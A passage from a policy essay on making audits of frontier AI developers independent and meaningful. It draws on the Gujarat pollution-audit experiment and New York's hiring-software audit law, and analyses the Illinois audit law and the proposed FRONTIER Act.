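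As safeguards, the system already barred audit firms from serving the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator decertify firms that filed inaccurate reports. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 rupees at a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in the study. Many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

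Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to test another system in 2009 and 2010. Of 473 factories in two regions, they randomly placed 233 in the new system and left 240 in the old one. The new system had four features:

- **Random assignment:** The researchers assigned each factory an auditor, which it had to use.
- **Central payment:** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever the report said. The researchers raised the money, so the factories did not fund the pool.
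- **Back-checks:** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonuses:** In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

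Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked some factories in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let them compare false reporting under both systems.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings of airborne particles that fell just below the legal limit | 73% | 39% |
| Back-check readings that fell in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants that auditors falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | About 5% |

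"Just below" here means between 75% and 100% of the limit. Under the old system, auditors reported 7% of factories as over the particle limit, but the back-checks showed that 59% were. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% across all pollutants.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing bad firms with good ones. This is a reason not to rely on an AI evaluator's good character alone, since the same people may behave differently when someone else pays them and checks their work.

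Factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of factories in the old system, or about a fifth of the usual spread between readings. Water pollution accounted for most of the reduction, and the effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. Part of the estimated reduction came from a few extremely dirty factories in the old system, and it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings.

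The share of readings within the legal limits barely rose, because almost all the reductions under honest audits came from the worst polluters. Duflo and colleagues link this to the regulator's penalties, which were much more likely to be serious for the worst offenders. Factories that exceeded a limit by less than 50% faced a closure notice or the loss of their power supply in under 10% of cases, compared with over 70% for those at more than ten times the limit.

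The experiment can't show how much each feature contributed, because every factory in the new system got all of them. The bonuses probably helped, since the pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonuses began, but something else could have changed then too. The study also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. They tentatively estimated that the new system cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits.

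### What would work for AI developers

Central payment and a fee high enough to cover the work would carry over most easily to audits of AI developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the lightest audit they describe costs at least $300,000. A $50,000 fee for a broad annual audit would be reason to suspect that the auditor had skipped much of the work, as auditors in Gujarat apparently did.

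Having a public body assign auditors would also work, but a lottery makes less sense with so few developers and auditors. The body would have to rule out firms with conflicts of interest or without the right skills, which might leave only one or two. Developers would also meet the same auditors repeatedly, so they would still have reason to win them over. Assignments should last longer than a year, because a new auditor needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms for complex fields such as financial auditing for the same reason.

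Back-checks work even better for some compliance findings than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so the engineers had to return quickly. Access logs don't change if the developer preserves them, so even a year later a second team could repeat the comparison that exposed the nine-day gap at Alder, the imaginary developer.

With only six developers, re-auditing 20% of them would mean about one company a year. Re-checking part of every audit would be better. Suppose an auditor reports 50 findings and a second team repeats 10 of them at random. If the auditor falsified one, the second team has a 20% chance of picking it. If the auditor falsified five, the chance of picking at least one is 69%. The second team would need its own access to the evidence, which is another reason to preserve it.

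An auditor's judgment about risk can't be checked against a measurement, as a pollution report can. If one auditor thinks a biology test is adequate and another disagrees, nobody can tell from the disagreement who is right. Paying bonuses for accuracy on such judgments would be a mistake, because accuracy would have to be scored by agreement with other auditors, and auditors would earn more by predicting their colleagues' opinions than by reporting their own. A public body could instead pay bonuses for finding errors planted in a developer's records, because it would know the right answers, and use second opinions on judgments only to expose weak reasoning.

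Enforcement might be the main weakness, since the fines in Illinois are trivial for the largest developers. Better incentives could therefore lead auditors to report more honestly without changing developers' conduct much, unless customers, investors or the public react to the reports.

### How developers can influence an auditor without the fee

Consulting can be worth more to a firm than auditing. If an accounting firm earns $2 million a year from auditing a developer and $20 million from advising it, a harsh report puts $22 million at risk. Brundage and colleagues want strict boundaries between the two kinds of work. The simplest rule would bar a firm from selling a developer anything else while auditing it and for a year or two before and after. This would shrink the pool of auditors, since some large firms would rather keep the consulting.

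Auditors may also hope for a job at the company they audit. The METR team member who received an offer from Anthropic declined it, but others might not. A cooling-off period would prevent auditors from joining a developer soon after auditing it, and prevent a developer's former employees from auditing it soon after they leave. But a long cooling-off period would make it harder to recruit auditors. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, a series of forum posts, that METR already has to compete with developers for staff. Paying auditors during the cooling-off period would make recruiting them less difficult.

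Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees of a developer could work on narrow technical questions as subcontractors instead of leading the audit. A subcontractor could then do all the real work under the lead auditor's name. They recommend requiring the lead auditor to sign the findings, a requirement that has improved results in financial auditing.

Owning shares in a developer gives an auditor a direct financial interest in a favorable audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from directly holding equity in the company they audit, and would require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. A total ban on equity would exclude many experts who used to work at developers, some of whom cannot easily sell their shares. Barnes, for example, once held OpenAI equity and had only occasional opportunities to sell it. OpenAI did not allow gifts or donations of the shares,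 so Barnes made a legally binding pledge in 2021 to donate 80% of any OpenAI equity. A pledge removes most of the personal gain, although the donor may still care how much the charity receives. Index funds create a milder problem, because many people own small stakes in AI companies through them without choosing to.

An auditor who takes no money from a developer can still depend on it for access. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may avoid findings that could lead developers to deny them access to future models. Charities face this pressure as much as businesses do. METR, for example, needs developers' cooperation for its deepest work. A legal right of access for the whole term of the audit would remove most of this pressure. The developer should be able to complain about a careless auditor, but an outside body should decide whether to replace the auditor. Kalkar and colleagues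 also want laws to let assessors report insufficient evidence as a valid finding, so that a company can't pass by withholding information.

A developer that controls publication can also soften a report. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, has published some assessments independently of developers and plans to do so again when it would help transparency. A compliance auditor could likewise have the right to publish its report after giving the developer a few weeks to correct errors and identify hazardous details. This would make it harder for the developer to suppress a critical report, but if the auditor misjudged what was safe to publish, the mistake could be impossible to undo.

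Social ties are the hardest to regulate. Many evaluators and developers' safety staff know each other, and some share offices or homes. An auditor may hesitate to embarrass a friend and not notice the bias. An auditor's beliefs can also bias their judgment. Someone who thinks Anthropic is the most responsible developer may excuse its lapses, and someone who thinks nobody should build frontier models may treat a minor lapse as proof of recklessness. Kalkar and colleagues consider political and ideological conflicts of interest harder to identify and contain than financial ones, and call for research on how they affect evaluators' judgments.

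Disclosure is the easiest remedy for all these conflicts, but it intrudes on auditors' privacy and doesn't remove the bias. It works best when someone acts on it. For example, an auditor whose close friend runs the safety team at Anthropic could audit Google instead. For less obvious ties, the audit team could include an accountant or security specialist from outside the AI safety community, who may not know the technology as well but has fewer friends who would be upset by a critical audit.

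### Rotation, oversight and liability

Rotation limits how close an auditor and a developer can become, and a new auditor may discover what the old one missed. But Gujarat already limited auditors' terms to three years when auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, so rotation does little if every available auditor has the same incentives. Rotation also leaves less time for auditing. If a new auditor spends four months learning a developer's systems, that takes up 11% of a three-year term and 33% of a one-year term. Replacing team members on different dates would preserve more knowledge than replacing the whole firm.

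Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit oversight body that could inspect audits and revoke auditors' credentials. It would be the natural organization to assign auditors and arrange re-checks. But it would also need experts, who are scarce, and developers could lobby it. A levy could fund it, provided that developers' employees did not control its board.

Liability gives auditors a reason to resist pressure because a false report could cost them more than losing a client. But it can discourage small nonprofits from auditing, and the FRONTIER Act would make licensed assessors immune from most lawsuits. One compromise would be to fine auditors up to several times the audit fee for deliberate or reckless misstatements. That would hurt a dishonest firm without making an honest nonprofit liable for a catastrophe.

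### What the Illinois law and the federal bill leave open

The Act passed by the Illinois General Assembly and the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, contain rules on auditors' conflicts of interest, while the White House accord does not define independence. The FRONTIER Act has one set of rules for compliance auditors and another for the independent verification organizations (IVOs) that would assess the largest developers' safeguards.

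| | Illinois audit | FRONTIER Act compliance audit | FRONTIER Act assessment by an IVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who chooses the auditor?** | The developer | The developer | The developer, from licensed IVOs |
| **Can either party have a financial interest in the other?** | No | No | Depends on future regulations |
| **Can the fee depend on the findings?** | No | No | Depends on future regulations |
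| **What must auditors disclose?** | Staff conflicts and how the auditor manages them | The same | Funding sources and revenue; the lead assessor must certify that the IVO has no conflicts |
| **Are there specific rules on rotation, consulting or job moves?** | No | No | Depends on future regulations |
| **Can officials order a re-check?** | No express power | No express power | Yes |
| **Who receives the report first?** | The developer | The developer | The developer and the Under Secretary for AI Security, at the same time |

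The rules for compliance auditors block the most obvious abuses, such as a bonus for a favorable report. But neither text defines "financial interest". A firm with a $20 million consulting contract with the developer could argue that it merely sells services, which both texts allow an auditor to do. The ban on financial interests also applies to the developer and the audit organization, so if an individual auditor owned the developer's shares, the organization might only have to disclose this in its report.

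The Illinois law doesn't stop an auditor from negotiating a job with the developer during an audit, and the developer can switch auditors the next year without explaining why. Illinois could easily address part of this by requiring developers to publish their reasons for changing auditors and giving the old auditor a right to reply. The state's penalties apply only to developers, so an auditor that signed a misleading report would mainly risk its reputation. The developer might face a fine if a court found that the audit was not independent.

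The bill's rules for IVOs could be much stronger, but that depends on regulations that the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write. An IVO's subcontractors would have to meet the same conflict-of-interest rules as the IVO, which would make it harder for an IVO with no conflicts of its own to use experts who have them. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate an IVO's findings. This resembles Gujarat's back-checks, except that the bill does not require the extra assessments to be random, regular or done by a different IVO.

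The regulations would also have to address how IVOs are paid. Developers would choose the IVOs and presumably pay them, so an IVO could earn all its income from the industry it was supposed to be independent of. The Under Secretary could cap the share of an IVO's revenue that comes from any one developer, but with so few developers, a strict cap might leave no eligible IVOs. Paying IVOs from a common pool would avoid the problem, though Congress would probably have to authorize it.

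Brundage and colleagues wanted progress by the end of 2026 on alternatives to having the audited company pay. Illinois lawmakers kept that model, but the Act also charges large developers a proportional share of the state's cost of administering the law. An amendment could replace this model by adding audit fees to that charge and having a state agency assign the auditors. The audit requirement starts in January 2028, so legislators could still make the change before Illinois auditors come to depend on developers for business.

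## Can audits make companies look safe without making them safer?

An independent auditor's report can be accurate and still mislead people. For example, a developer that promises only to give each new model a short biology quiz will pass a compliance audit if it runs every quiz on time. It can then advertise that it passed an independent safety audit. Critics call this audit-washing, which means using an audit to appear safe or accountable when the audit gives little reason to think so.

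Their argument makes four claims:

- People who hear that an outsider audited a company assume that the company is safe.
- The company influences what the auditor examines and which criteria apply.
- The report says little or nothing about what the auditor did not examine.
- Because the problem looks solved, pressure for stronger rules fades.

The claim about stronger rules is the most serious, because it would make a weak audit worse than no audit at all.

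### Where the criticism comes from

Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, made an early version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). Auditing had spread in Britain from company accounts to hospitals, schools and universities. Power described many of these audits as rituals that reassured the public more than they informed it. Auditors often checked an organization's internal controls instead of the quality of its work, and organizations reshaped their work to make it easier to audit. When an audit failed to prevent a scandal, people usually responded by demanding more auditing.

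A compliance audit of a safety framework fits this description fairly well, since the auditor mostly checks whether the company followed its own process. But some processes matter for safety. For example, Alder, the imaginary developer, forbids anyone to use a model before the biology test results are in, a rule that would protect people if the test were good.

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu applied the idea to AI in a 2022 paper on audit-washing for the German Marshall Fund, a think tank. They supported auditing but warned that a poor audit could excuse the harms it was supposed to reduce. They wanted anyone proposing an AI audit to specify who would conduct it, what they would examine, why, and by which standards. *Outsider Oversight*, by Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), also favored improving audits rather than abandoning them. It compared audits in finance, health and environmental regulation,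 and concluded that audits were unlikely to hold AI companies accountable unless the institutions around them were carefully designed.

### New York's audits of hiring software

The most relevant test so far is New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023 and was the first law to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. Employers that use certain software to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year, post a summary of the results online and notify applicants.

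The auditor calculates impact ratios, which compare how often the software favors people of each sex and race. If it advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4 divided by 0.5, or 0.8. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software without breaking this particular law.

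Employers also have wide discretion over whether the law covers them. It applies only if they rely on the software alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or let it overrule other conclusions, so two companies could use the same product and only one would need an audit. For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners and found that industry lobbying had narrowed the definition so far that most companies considered their software exempt.

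For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 Cornell University students looked for the audits in late 2023. Acting as job seekers, they spent up to 30 minutes searching for each of 391 employers. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask whether any documents had been missed. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants, and only 11 employers had published both.

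The other 373 employers had not necessarily skipped a required audit. Some may not have used such software, or may have decided that the law didn't cover the way they used it. Others may have put the report where nobody could find it. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", where outsiders can count the employers that complied but can't tell how many broke the law.

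The audits that employers published may have been unusually favorable. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors said in interviews that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that line. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not post it. Employers had a reason to hide bad results, because applicants could use them in a discrimination lawsuit, which could cost far more than the city's fines. Wright and colleagues put those fines at no more than $547,500 a year.

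### How companies described the results

A larger collection of audits had less favorable results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published by November 2024, 53% of which included at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier finding because one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

Many of the ratios were also unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the auditor did not know the race or sex of some applicants. For the audits that disclosed the number of such applicants, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of those applicants belonged to the group in question, compared with 28% if they resembled the other applicants. Some audits used randomly generated scores instead of real applicants.

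Companies made sweeping claims anyway. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not appear to include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. When the law took effect, one news outlet wrongly told readers that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist".

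These examples show that companies and journalists overstated what the audits covered, but not how many people believed the exaggerated claims. Most job seekers probably never saw an audit.

### What the state comptroller found

City officials did little to correct the problems. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). Three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department that enforces the law. City staff had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits.

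In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose firm DCI Consulting sells these audits, explain that the 17 potential violations concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The city agreed to adopt 10 of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Partly because of limited resources, it declined to fully investigate the potential violations or to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints. It also saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but this is weak reassurance because the department relied mainly on complaints and did not receive most of the test calls.

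The New York evidence strongly supports the claims that companies shape audits and that reports omit important limits. It gives much less support to the claim that audits relieve pressure for stronger rules, because researchers and the comptroller used the published audits to argue for stricter ones.

### Does this apply to frontier developers?

New York's biggest problem, not knowing who should have had an audit, would be smaller for frontier AI. Thousands of employers operate in the city, but only a handful of companies build frontier models, so people would notice if OpenAI published no audit. Illinois law also bases the audit requirement on a developer's computing power and revenue, not on how the developer describes its own decision-making.

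Null compliance could still occur among less prominent developers, because outsiders often don't know how much computing power a company used to train a model. It already occurs with voluntary promises. Anthropic and G42, for example, promised compliance reviews but have not published them.

Auditors should also find it easier to get the records they need from a frontier developer, because it holds most of them itself. Most employers in New York buy their hiring software, so their auditors need data from a vendor that the law does not regulate.

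New York's Local Law 144 defines the impact ratio so that it can never exceed 1, but Gerchick and colleagues found a ratio above 1 in 54% of the audits, generally because auditors disagreed about which group to use for comparison. If auditors can't apply a simple formula consistently, they will probably find it harder to agree on whether a developer "substantially complied" with a vague framework. In Illinois, as in New York, the company hires the auditor, the law sets no minimum standard for what the company does, and a bad result does not oblige the company to change anything.

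### A clean report on a weak framework

A framework audit could mislead people even if the auditor did everything right. Anthropic was open about limiting its promised 2024 review to procedure, but someone who later heard only that Anthropic had passed an outside audit would not know about the limit.

How much a clean compliance report should reassure people depends on how likely the framework is to be good enough. Someone might think there is an 80% chance that Alder's framework is good enough and an independent 70% chance that Alder followed it. The chance that both are true is then 56%. If an audit that catches 90% of breaches found none, the chance that Alder followed the framework would rise to about 96%, and the chance that both are true would rise to 77%.

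For someone who thinks the framework has only a 30% chance of being good enough, the same report would raise the overall chance from 21% to 29%. Alder could advertise the result with the same sentence in either case. Anyone who took "audited" to mean "safe" would be somewhat overconfident about the strong framework and badly wrong about the weak one.

Companies could also use the word "audit" for narrower checks. Stelling and colleagues note that OpenAI's framework requires outside stress testing of safeguards but does not commit the company to an audit of its compliance with the framework. A developer with a similar policy could call a successful stress test a safety audit, even if nobody had checked how it decided to release the model.

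### The case for narrow audits

Defenders of compliance audits can reply that broken promises matter too. Alder's audit could not show whether the biology test was any good, but it exposed the nine-day gap and the faulty software behind it. If a company's framework contains even a few valuable promises, an audit that makes the company keep them reduces risk.

Audits also create records that others can use. New York's audits were often poor, but without them the comptroller could not have found 17 potential problems. A signed audit report can create legal liability. If an Illinois developer claimed to have followed its framework after its auditor had reported a material deviation, the state attorney general would have strong evidence that the claim was misleading.

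There is some evidence that an imperfect law can change companies' internal practices. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the New York law had led clients to document their AI systems and think about using them responsibly. Another called the law "the first pancake", which usually turns out badly but makes the later ones better. These auditors earn money from the law, so they have a reason to see benefits in it. In a more independent example, an employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using such software for New York jobs to comply with the law. But nobody knows whether the people who took over the decisions were less biased.

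Liability can lead companies to hide bad results, which may be why New York employers kept unfavorable audits to themselves. A frontier developer would find it harder to hide an entire audit that the law required, but it could still write vaguer promises so that the auditor finds fewer violations.

Defenders also argue that legislators can start with a narrow audit and make it stricter later. New York's experience is discouraging, because lobbying narrowed the law before it took effect, and more than two years later the city was still promising to enforce the existing rules properly. Frontier AI looks more hopeful so far. Within weeks of Illinois enacting its compliance audit, members of Congress proposed adding adequacy assessments. But on the day companies signed the White House accord, AI adviser David Sacks treated its goal as already achieved.

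### Rules for presenting audit results

Legislators could prevent much of the confusion by regulating how auditors and companies present the results.

Every report and summary should begin with a standard statement of which framework version, models and period the auditor examined, and whether the auditor assessed the framework's adequacy. The statement should also give one of the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose. Officials would have to reject any report without a complete statement. Local Law 144 requires companies to disclose when they first used the software, but Gerchick and colleagues could not find that date in 86% of the audits.

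*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) recommends making companies disclose the key parts of audit findings. For frontier developers, these should include every material deviation and every promise the auditor could not test. Gerchick and colleagues also want a government agency to publish all audits in one place and companies to keep old ones online, because some New York audits disappeared when newer versions replaced them at the same web address. Illinois developers already have to send their reports to two state offices, so the state could set up such a collection cheaply.

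Voluntary audits need another safeguard, because a company can commission three and publish only the most favorable one. Medical researchers register clinical trials before starting them, partly so that others can notice missing results. Developers could register audits in the same way.

Auditors should publish the rules they use to decide whether a company passes. Readers could then see whether the company passed a demanding test or one that was almost impossible to fail.

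**Advertising.** A company that mentions an audit in its marketing should have to say what kind of audit it was, link to the report and disclose any material deviation. It should not be allowed to call itself "audited for safety" after a compliance audit. Alder might have to use a sentence like this one:

> An independent auditor found that Alder followed its own safety framework in 2028, with one material exception. The auditor did not assess whether the framework is good enough.

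Illinois's ban on misleading statements about compliance may not be enough, because a company could exaggerate its safety without saying anything false about its framework. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidance on environmental advertising is a better model. Its 2012 Green Guides advised companies not to use environmental seals that don't make clear what they are based on. A general "safety audited" badge for AI wouldn't make that clear either.

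These rules would help some readers more than others. Wright and colleagues cite research showing that disclosure helps only some people in some circumstances, and can backfire. Job seekers in New York had little time to read technical reports and few alternatives if they disliked the results. Insurers, regulators and large customers can hire experts to read a framework audit, so clear scope statements should help them. The general public will mostly see headlines, which advertising rules do not cover.

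### The criticism that remains

Even an audit report that states its limits clearly would not strengthen a weak framework, and a narrow audit could take the place of a stronger rule. A legislator could understand that nobody had assessed whether the framework was adequate and still decide that an annual audit was enough for now. Companies could encourage that decision, without lying, by pointing to the cost of the audits they already undergo.

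The rules on presentation do not answer this version of the criticism, but it is a good reason to oppose a compliance audit only if a stronger law is realistically available. If the alternative is no outside check, the narrow audit is still an improvement. Legislators who settle for a narrow audit could reduce the danger by setting a date in the same law for deciding whether to add minimum standards or adequacy assessments.

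Illinois's first full-year audit reports, which will probably appear in 2029, will be an early test. If auditors find many promises too vague to check, officials will have good evidence for demanding stricter frameworks. If legislators instead cite clean reports as a reason to leave the law alone, the most serious part of the critics' argument will have proved right.
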